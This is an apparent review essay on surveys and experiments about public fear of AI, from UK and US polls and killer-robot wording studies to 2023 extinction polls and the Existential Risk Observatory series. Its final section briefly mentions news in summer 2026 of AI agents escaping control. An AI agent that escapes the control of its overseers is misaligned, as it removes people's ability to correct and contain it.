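*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported a survey of 1,078 people in the UK about eight things AI might do. The list came from Cave and Dihal's earlier analysis of English-language stories about intelligent machines, which found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that machines will free people from work comes with the fear that they will make people unnecessary.

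The respondents belonged to a BBC market research panel of more than 20,000 people. Every panel member received an invitation, so those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Respondents scored each prospect from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), then scored how likely it was. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
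|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships (fear) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people (fear) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us (fear) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Make us more machine than human (fear) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons (hope) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
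| Become the perfect friend (hope) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Transform medicine so that we could live forever (hope) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make daily life easier (hope) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |

Two of the supposed hopes, better weapons and the perfect friend, worried more people than they excited. The best-known fear was of being replaced. Cave and colleagues admit that they worded it badly, since it covers relationships as well as jobs and overlaps with the fear of preferring machines to people. The fear they call "Uprising" is also milder than its name, because people read only that computers might become more powerful than us, with no mention of an attack.

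Only 20% had heard the story that people might come to prefer AI to human company, yet 51% were concerned about it, so roughly three in ten or more were worried by something they didn't remember hearing about. If films and news were the main source of fear, you'd expect the two figures to be closer.

Differences between groups give mixed evidence about where the stories came from. More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, and Cave and colleagues suggest this is because science fiction was long aimed at boys. But people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard this than others (39% against 47%), which surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator.

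Before showing anyone the list, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% talked about computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. About 8% expressed some anxiety, many of them in a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator* and six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title contains the term they were asked to describe.

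So people rarely mentioned films when describing AI in their own words. Films may still have influenced them, since someone who thinks of AI as a robot may have got that picture from a film without naming one. The question was also about what AI is, not what is frightening about it, so 8% is a poor estimate of how many people were afraid.

Most respondents (62%) didn't think they could influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Some blamed their age or lack of expertise, and others said companies and politicians never listen.

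### Careful management in the United States

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI in June 2018. The polling firm YouGov supplied the sample and matched it to the population by age, sex, race and education. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it and most of the rest were neutral.

A much larger share, 82%, agreed that the technology requires careful management, and 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe took this statement from a 2017 Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Commission. According to *Appendix C*, a set of additional results from GovAI, their research centre at Oxford, agreement averaged 88% across the European Union and ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. Agreement was lower among Americans mainly because 12% of them answered "don't know", compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, about 93%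 agreed in both groups.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the word "robots" changed people's answers by randomly giving each person a version of the statement about AI, robots, or both. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, 84% agreed with the version about AI alone, 82% with the one about robots alone and just under 82% with the one about both. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer was 0.09 lower for "robots" and 0.03 lower for "AI and robots" than for AI alone, but neither difference was statistically significant.

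This counts a little against the idea that robots make people anxious because of films. But nearly everyone with an opinion agreed with every version, so changing a word could do little to increase support. People could also agree to "careful management" without giving anything up. The 82% could include people who wanted to ban some uses of AI and people who only wanted companies to test their products.

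### Which dangers Americans ranked highest

At the start of their survey, before defining AI, Zhang and Dafoe asked each person about five risks from a list of 15 global risks. On average, people put the chance of harmful consequences from AI within ten years at 45%. That tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list, far below natural disasters (69%) and cyber attacks (68%). People rated only the failure to address climate change as less severe than AI.

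Later in the survey, people judged how likely some of 13 possible problems from AI were to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. They rated surveillance and fake or harmful online content most likely, at 69% each, followed by data privacy (67%) and AI-assisted cyber attacks (66%). Unemployment was at 62%. Autonomous weapons and a critical failure of an AI system were among the least likely, at 55% each. The question described a critical failure as an accident that could kill at least a tenth of humanity.

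People rated all 13 as important for companies and governments to manage, with averages between 2.47 and 2.62 out of 3. The catastrophic failure came last even on importance. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people rated it lower because they thought it improbable, since a disaster of that size would matter more than unfair hiring if it happened.

Respondents expressed more fear when asked about a more powerful machine. Zhang and Dafoe described "high-level machine intelligence" that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction, and 5% chose "extremely good". These answers fit with AI's low ranking among global risks if people expected the worst effects to come after ten years.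 People may also have imagined different machines when answering the two questions, since the risk question came before any description of what AI could do.

Fear for jobs had not clearly grown. Between 1983 and 2003, the National Science Foundation repeatedly asked Americans whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about "automation and AI", about half disagreed, close to the historical level. Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, but "don't know" was 18 points higher, perhaps because of the new wording or the switch from telephone to online interviews. Giving some people a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years made no detectable difference.

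No organization was widely trusted to develop AI. About half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%), compared with 44% for technology companies. Facebook scored lowest, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it. For managing AI in the public interest, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, but only 26% had that much in the federal government, the institution most able to require the careful management people wanted.

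### Four texts about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe's other main experiment tested whether a short text could change support for particular policies. All participants read that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for weapons, surveillance and similar uses. A control group read only this, and a second group also read an argument for staying ahead of China.

The remaining two groups read the same warning that a race could cause catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. One group's version ended with Musk saying that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other's ended with Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also use it for good.

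| Text | Invest more in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| Warning with Musk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Warning with Hawking | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the Musk version had a statistically significant effect, and only on views about military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it decreased agreement by 27%, which is the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6.

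Even this small effect may not come from the warning, because the group that read the same warning with Hawking's words answered almost exactly like the control group. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the alarm it caused. The effect could also be due to chance. Three texts and two policies make six comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold would be about one in four.

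None of the texts reliably changed support for cooperation with China, so a warning of catastrophe, at least one only a paragraph or two long, did little to move people towards the more cautious policy. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev also found that different descriptions of AI affected some emotions but had no discernible effect on opinions. Participants' written answers suggested that killer robots from entertainment had helped form their idea of AI.

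### Do people believe the films?

Specialists often assume that the public gets its ideas about AI from fiction. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the state of the technology. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked the public directly.

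The researchers began with focus groups of staff and students at the University of Texas at Austin. Participants watched clips from films including *Terminator 2* and discussed whether such events could happen. Even after this prompting, they raised bias, privacy and surveillance more often than doomsday. One participant considered a catastrophe realistic, but imagined a machine that destroys the world by accident while trying to improve some product.

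In spring 2020, researchers surveyed 1,222 Americans, using quotas for age, education and sex, and asked them to pick from a list what they thought AI could do. About 51% said it could replace human jobs, 44% that it could run surveillance on people, and 19% that it could take over the world. These answers show what people believed AI could do, not how much it worried them. When asked about the future of AI, 49% were optimistic and 20% pessimistic.

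People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs, as were people who got information from the news. Many used both sources, so it is hard to separate their effects, and people may not remember where they learned something.

Nader and colleagues found stronger relationships when they asked whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. Among those who said it does, 54% thought AI could replace jobs, compared with 69% of those who said it doesn't. The figures for surveillance were 45% and 59%. People who found the portrayals realistic were also more likely to be optimistic about AI and to imagine having an affectionate relationship with one.

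They were also slightly more likely to believe in a takeover (24% to 19%). Nader and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the margin of error for the gap between these two groups is about 7 points, so chance could explain it. Their test may also have included a third group, people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals were realistic, and this group was the least likely to believe in a takeover.

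These correlations don't show that films changed anyone's mind. Someone who already thinks a machine could be good company will presumably find *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with one, more realistic. Still, the people in this survey who trusted the films most were more hopeful, which weakens the simple version of the common account, in which believing the films means fearing AI.

### Using AI without noticing

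Americans were already using AI every day in these years, but many didn't know it. Zhang and Dafoe asked 493 of their respondents which of ten technologies use AI, and the correct answer was all ten. While 64% picked robots that interact with people and 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri, only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Some people were probably answering carelessly, since only 62% of another group agreed that social robots use robotics. People in Nader and colleagues' survey also made the opposite mistake, with about a third thinking wireless networks were AI.

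Similarly, Poles surveyed about examples of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car, according to *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from surveys around the world that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as human-like.

People familiar with the technology were more likely to approve of it, as in Lee's 1963 computer survey. In Zhang and Dafoe's sample, 58% of people with experience of computer science or programming supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without. The relationship remained after Zhang and Dafoe accounted for education, income and other characteristics, although people who like technology are also more likely to learn programming.

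People could still have bad experiences with AI without calling it that. Someone annoyed by an advertisement that seemed to draw on too much personal information, or by false stories in a news feed, would probably have blamed Facebook. A few months before Zhang and Dafoe's survey, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The problems Americans ranked as most likely in the survey, such as surveillance, online manipulation and loss of privacy, closely matched that news. By the definition used here, many of these fears were already experience-driven years before most people had talked to a chatbot.

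None of these surveys asked people to name their fears about AI without giving them a list, so the results don't show which fears would have come to mind first. When asked what AI was, people most often thought of robots or thinking computers, and a few added that it was scary. They chose jobs, surveillance and privacy when researchers offered those as dangers, and a substantial minority expressed worry about human survival when a question raised it.

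In late 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute began a national survey of attitudes to AI in Britain, reported in *How do people feel about AI* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks into the fieldwork.

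## Does science fiction make people afraid? The killer-robot experiments

A dispute about weapons has produced better evidence on whether films make people afraid than ordinary surveys have. In 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The following spring, it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

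Critics complained that the campaigners were using the language of films to frighten people. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes Gregory McNeal, who accused Human Rights Watch in Forbes of "scare tactics" on a subject full of complex legal and moral questions. One of the blog's readers worried instead that a comic-book name would remind people of the Terminator and let anyone with a stake in the weapons belittle the issue.

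Both complaints assume that the name changes what people think of the weapons.

### Changing the name

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who wrote the post, had tested that assumption in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the polling firm YouGov. The first question was about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half the respondents read a version in dry military language about weapons, and half read one about "lethal robots", which sound more like soldiers than equipment. The second question, about a campaign to ban the technology, used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for half the respondents and "killer robots" for the other half.

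The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported a ban campaign under either name. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that already existed.

With 500 people reading each version, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 points, so a shift of a few points could have gone undetected. But McNeal blames the label for much of the public's alarm, which would require a larger effect.

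The result is weaker evidence about the effect of films in general. Someone who reads about a machine that decides whom to kill may think of the Terminator even if the word "robot" never appears. If so, films could have frightened both groups equally, and the experiment would have found no difference. The average could also stay the same if the phrase "killer robots" alarmed some people and struck others as silly.

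The groups most opposed to the weapons did not appear to be those who knew least about them. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported stronger opposition among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, with the strongest among active-duty troops. The active-duty result deserves little weight, because these troops make up well under 1% of American adults and a sample of 1,000 would normally include only a handful. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* adds that opposition was concentrated among highly educated and well-informed people. It was strongest at the two ends of the political spectrum and slightly more common among men than women.

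### People who had seen the films

Carpenter and Kevin Young, also a political scientist, later tested the effect of films directly, as they explain in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this question before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. If thinking about such films makes people afraid, the first group should have been more hostile to the weapons.

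Young and Carpenter found no significant difference, and the label "killer robots" again had no effect. Their study may not independently confirm the earlier result. They refer to an earlier exploratory analysis, and their sample size and test of the label match the 2013 survey, so they may have analysed the same answers more thoroughly.

In the experiments, only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first.

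The researchers didn't randomly assign people to watch science fiction, so the difference between fans and others could come from age, interest in technology or some other trait. They did randomise the order of the questions, so the effect of that order is better evidence of cause, and it suggests that reminding fans of the films made them more hostile. But researchers who find no effect in a whole sample and then look at smaller groups will sometimes find one by chance. Even a real effect on a small group of enthusiasts couldn't explain why most Americans opposed the weapons.

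Only a few respondents mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their opinions in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. People don't always know where their opinions came from, and some may have been embarrassed to cite a film, but the answers fit the rest of the evidence.

### What happens when the survey mentions soldiers' lives

Carpenter's survey was relevant to international law because Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens clause. The clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law has no specific rule. Campaigners can cite it against autonomous weapons if most people find them abhorrent.

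In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment that complicated the argument. Some respondents read a question much like Carpenter's. Others were also told about a military context, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

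Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that a survey can get almost any answer by supplying the right assumptions. Her own respondents had worried that civilians would die, robots would malfunction and war would become more likely, but Horowitz had tested only considerations that favoured the weapons. She compared this to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is ticking and torture works. She also argued that conscience is about what people think is right, even when something else would be useful.

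She pointed out that Horowitz's respondents leaned against the weapons when they read no context, with 48% opposed and 38% in favour. She also claimed that 50% remained "strongly opposed" after reading the favourable context, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% figure if that context increased support.

Horowitz answered that he had told some people the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was, so he hadn't described them as worse. He also argued that her plain question wasn't neutral, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and the answer will look like an objection to autonomy. He thought most people know little about the subject, so their opinions will depend on how politicians and campaigners present it.

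Horowitz has the better argument about how a real debate would go, because a government that wanted these weapons would certainly talk about soldiers' lives. But its opponents would talk about dead civilians, and his experiment left out that argument. Carpenter is right that we can therefore learn little about conscience from it.

The disagreement between Horowitz and Carpenter also bears on whether films make people afraid. People's opinions of autonomous weapons changed when a survey described what the weapons would do. If the phrase "killer robots" were very frightening, it should have changed their opinions too. The comparison is rough because Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), whereas Carpenter's sample was meant to represent the country.

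### Pictures of Skynet

A phrase may be too weak to test the effect of film imagery, because people have to picture the robot themselves. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they showed 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, with or without images. One group saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous machine from an *Avengers* film. Other groups saw friendly household robots, products such as Amazon's smart speaker, or no images.

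The researchers also varied the text. Some people read that AI could make life safer and solve many problems, while others read that it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". The rest read both statements or neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where higher numbers mean more support for AI.

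The images had no detectable effect on their own. The warning had no clear effect either. People who read it scored 2.41, compared with 2.50 for those who read no extra text. The only texts that differed significantly from each other were the warning and the hopeful statement, whose readers scored 2.59.

The combinations of image and text mattered somewhat more. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Amazon and Siri images with the hopeful text. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with AI didn't know what to conclude from a picture without a matching text.

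That seems plausible, but the gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect. With 16 combinations and about 120 people in each, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, even if neither the texts nor the pictures did anything. The overall pattern was statistically significant, though Bingaman and colleagues call it small.

A film image may strengthen a warning that someone is already giving. The researchers found this effect when they measured opinions immediately after one short exposure.

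### Science-fiction fans and support for technology

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) tested whether frequent viewers of science fiction are more hostile to AI, as they should be if years of viewing build up fear in a way that one picture can't. They surveyed Americans in March and again about six months later, when 1,205 of them responded. How often people watched science fiction didn't predict their support for AI in March or whether that support had changed by the autumn.

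Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. The statistical model implies that among people who followed technology news nearly every day but rarely talked about new technology, each step up in viewing went with about 0.2 points more support in the autumn, after accounting for their support in March. Among people who talked about new technology nearly every day but rarely followed technology news, each step up went with about 0.25 points less support. Brewer and colleagues had expected the first pattern, because news coverage of AI was mostly favourable at the time. But few people have either of these sets of habits, and adding the combinations to the model explained less than 1% more of the variation in attitudes.

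The March survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. About 11% mentioned science fiction, compared with about 2% in the earlier British survey, which worded its question differently. Those who mentioned it were no more or less supportive of AI than anyone else. A few named friendly machines such as Data from *Star Trek*.

About 13% described a danger, and these people were less supportive. The most common specific danger, mentioned by 56 people, was that AI would take over or end the world. Surveillance (39) and job losses (38) came next, and together they were mentioned more often than a takeover. The takeover answers give some support to the common account that science fiction makes people afraid of AI, but frequent science-fiction viewers were no more likely than others to think of AI as dangerous.

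In other surveys, frequent viewers of science fiction have been more enthusiastic about some technologies than other people. In an opt-in survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and overall viewing. In another opt-in survey, from December 2022, frequent viewers were more supportive of AI-generated art and more likely to expect it to take artists' jobs.

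People excited by the idea of living on Mars will probably enjoy films about it, so the films may not be the cause of their excitement. But these correlations make it hard to argue that science fiction produces a general fear of technology. The same kind of person can want to upload a mind, worry about what AI will do to illustrators, and oppose autonomous weapons.

### Watching a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. One group watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. The other watched a science-fiction comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Both groups then answered questions about robots that care for elderly people.

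Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later.

But the film didn't make the students detectably more willing to use a robot carer. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the data are consistent with anything from a small decrease to a moderate increase. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that robots suited their values, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. Only the film was assigned at random, so these later links may not be causal. The last link is also close to circular, because a student who says that robot carers fit their values has nearly said they would use one.

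The film was also friendly. Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology and human arrogance might have had a more negative effect.

Other experiments show that dark fiction can change some opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, although many had assumed they would. The results concern politics rather than machines, but they are a reason not to conclude from Carpenter's label experiment that fiction doesn't affect attitudes. A story that holds someone's attention for an hour or two may change attitudes even if a two-word phrase can't.

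### Names, pictures and headlines

The evidence better supports a weaker claim about fiction. Films may give people a way to describe the dangers of AI, and journalists a way to report them, without determining how afraid anyone is.

For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying technical subjects. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a title as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to know the plot. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

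Most of the students thought the films exaggerated real problems rather than forecast the future, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The interviewers had asked them to imagine a very negative future, however unlikely, which was likely to bring film plots to mind. When asked for a very positive future, many struggled to think of more than robots that do the housework. Films had given them a detailed picture of disaster, but only a few students could think of a film that showed things going well.

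Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half in 2024 and 2025. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. This is some of the most direct evidence for a shift from fiction to experience, though it comes from two small, separate groups of students in one city. The shift was also incomplete, because some students thought recent progress had made the films more believable.

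Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film, which was the blog reader's worry in 2013. A few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to films they found too negative. Carpenter's survey found no sign that the phrase "killer robots" made the public less opposed to the weapons, but it included no question about whether people took the campaign less seriously.

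The campaigners seem to have aimed the name at the media. Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), an article on how science fiction enters policy debates. In the comments under her 2013 Duck of Minerva post, she said her conversations with campaigners suggested that the name had always been more about getting media attention, and that it seemed to have worked.

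The press took up the science fiction theme. The Economist ran a piece headed "Terminator or Robocop?", and a Wall Street Journal blog announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots at the United Nations. In 2014 one campaigner, Mary Wareham, also praised the messages of the new *RoboCop* film on the campaign's website. It is hard to say how much of the coverage was due to the campaign's name, since nobody ran the same campaign under a less striking name.

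## 2022 to 2024: chatbots in use and extinction in the headlines

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people were using it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

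If people became more afraid of AI after November 2022, the cause may have been using a chatbot, reading about chatbots, or hearing the people who build them talk about extinction. We can't tell which from the dates, because each event helped cause the next. The signatories of the March letter were reacting to the pace of new products, and newspapers covered the letter partly because readers now knew what a chatbot was. The causes may also have worked together. Someone who was surprised in February by how well ChatGPT wrote might have taken an article about extinction seriously in May, but ignored it a year earlier.

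In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence, up from 44% in 2015. Some of the rise therefore came before the letter, but the two polls were eight years apart, and Musk had been issuing warnings for most of that time.

Britain has a longer polling record. YouGov (2022) showed Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three. In February 2022, 7% chose robots or AI, compared with 5% in 2016, while 16% chose the bees dying out. AI was therefore a rare choice almost forty years after the first *Terminator* film, though the poll did not count people who would have ranked it fourth. About fifteen months later, 17% chose AI, and YouGov reported that nothing else on the list had gained. Yet Britons were no more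 likely than a year earlier to consider an extinction event likely.

The extinction statement itself may have added little, though *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to win public support for AI safety, rates it the most successful effort of its kind at getting public and media attention.

British opinion doesn't seem to have changed in response, though. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, answers from late 2023 were essentially the same as those from May.

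### The polls of spring 2023

On 3 April, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". When then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", 69% were in favour and 13% against.

YouGov repeated the question later that month with three different wordings. In mid-April the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own version, which *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes as more neutral. This version mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. AI Impacts, a research group that collected these polls, also lists one from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

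| Poll | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 leaders signed | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, later in April | Three versions, one with a counterargument | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Elsey and Moss, mid-April | Some leaders signed, others disagreed | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | A "legally enforced pause" on advanced research | 49% | 25% |

Wording may not be the main reason support looks weaker when the question is more balanced. YouGov's version with a counterargument got 60% support, about the same as its other two versions. The neutral option in the Rethink Priorities poll doesn't explain the whole gap either, because support still falls from 84% in the first poll to 67% in that one if we count only people who took a side. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from Prolific, an online pool of paid survey takers,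 and then adjusted the results to match the population.

In the poll of 3 April, YouGov (2023) also asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In response, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, while 40% were not very or not at all concerned. This was the last of three questions and came after the pause question, so everyone had just read that technology leaders saw profound risks to humanity.

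In May, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,415 American adults. The magazine *Reason* reports that 61% believed AI could threaten the future of civilisation and that more than two-thirds worried about its negative consequences. That wording is a paraphrase of the question. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely can still agree that it "could" happen.

Support for regulation varied too. In January, Monmouth found 55% of Americans in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, with 41% opposed. Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question in April and estimated 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The pause letter, published between the two polls, may have changed some minds, but the different samples could also explain the gap.

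The same two polls' results differed far more on whether AI would do good or harm. Monmouth found 9% expecting more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities estimated 48% for more good and 31% for more harm. Americans can't have changed their minds that much in three months, but the questions differed. Rethink Priorities let people say that they leaned only slightly one way, and Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspect that this description made people imagine something hostile. That is a guess, but it fits Lee's 1963 finding that the idea of a thinking machine was what disturbed people about computers.

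### Agreeing about the danger without worrying about it

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

This doesn't contradict YouGov's 46%. Elsey and Moss point out that someone who says they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. A person can think extinction would be terrible without thinking it likely or feeling anxious.

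Answers also depend on the time frame. In YouGov's April follow-up, which gave no time frame, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities specified one, 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

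People also expected AI to hurt others more than themselves. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey in which 1,099 Americans rated statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) between May and July 2023. Agreement that AI may harm the respondent personally averaged 4.39, compared with 4.94 for harm to people in the United States and 5.07 for harm to future generations. Agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4.

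A typical respondent might think that AI could end civilisation, that it probably won't, and that if it does, the victims will be people not yet born. That belief may be enough to make someone support a pause, but it is unlikely to worry them much. People also had more immediate worries. The news outlet NTD reported that 82% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll feared a recession.

Extinction was probably not the main concern of people who worried about AI every day. Elsey and Moss found that worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to be harmful overall than with expecting it to cause extinction. They suggest that people find job losses easier to picture, but also note that the question of whether AI will do more good or harm may capture every kind of concern at once.

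When asked how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, respondents guessed 18% on average, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have hidden their fears, since people sometimes attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit. But people also overestimate how common rare opinions are, so the gap is only weak evidence that they did.

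Daily worry then grew. Rethink Priorities found that 56% worried only a little or not at all by early 2025, down from 72% two years earlier, with most of the change happening by the summer of 2024. If you picked one person at random from the April 2023 survey and one from the 2025 survey, the person from 2025 would be the more worried 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Rethink Priorities misreads this figure as the share of adults who would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023, but it doesn't show how many individuals became more worried. Answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement have also changed slowly of late, with 50% more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% a year later (Pew Research Center, 2026).

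### Who thinks of AI without a list?

The best-known series of unprompted surveys comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of these risks. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first study, in which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific to test whether news items about AI risk changed their views. Before showing them anything, she asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The observatory counts people as "aware" if their answers include AI, robots or computers.

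About 7% of the Americans surveyed did so in December 2022, and 12% in April 2023. Existential Risk Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the second figure is 178% of the first, so the growth is 78%. Each survey included about 350 Americans, which gives the 5-point difference a margin of error of a little over 4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

ChatGPT was already out by the time of the December survey, which is often used as the baseline in comparisons of opinion before and after ChatGPT. The true baseline could have been lower. At least 80% of the April participants knew of ChatGPT, but the pause letter had also been in the news by then, so the series can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letter.

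The share was 15% in April 2024, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Otto reports 24% for December 2025, and the share reached 34% after the summer of 2026. The last two increases exceed their margins of error, which are 6 to 7 points with 300 people per survey. Existential Risk Observatory tentatively attributes the latest increase to faster AI progress and to that summer's news about AI agents escaping control. The timing is consistent with events raising people's fear of extinction, although the events themselves were break-ins.

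The observatory calls the method rough and says the 34% means little on its own. Prolific's members are more liberal and better educated than other Americans, as a commenter on Otto's summary warned. That distorts the percentage in any one survey more than the trend across surveys, unless the membership changed between them.

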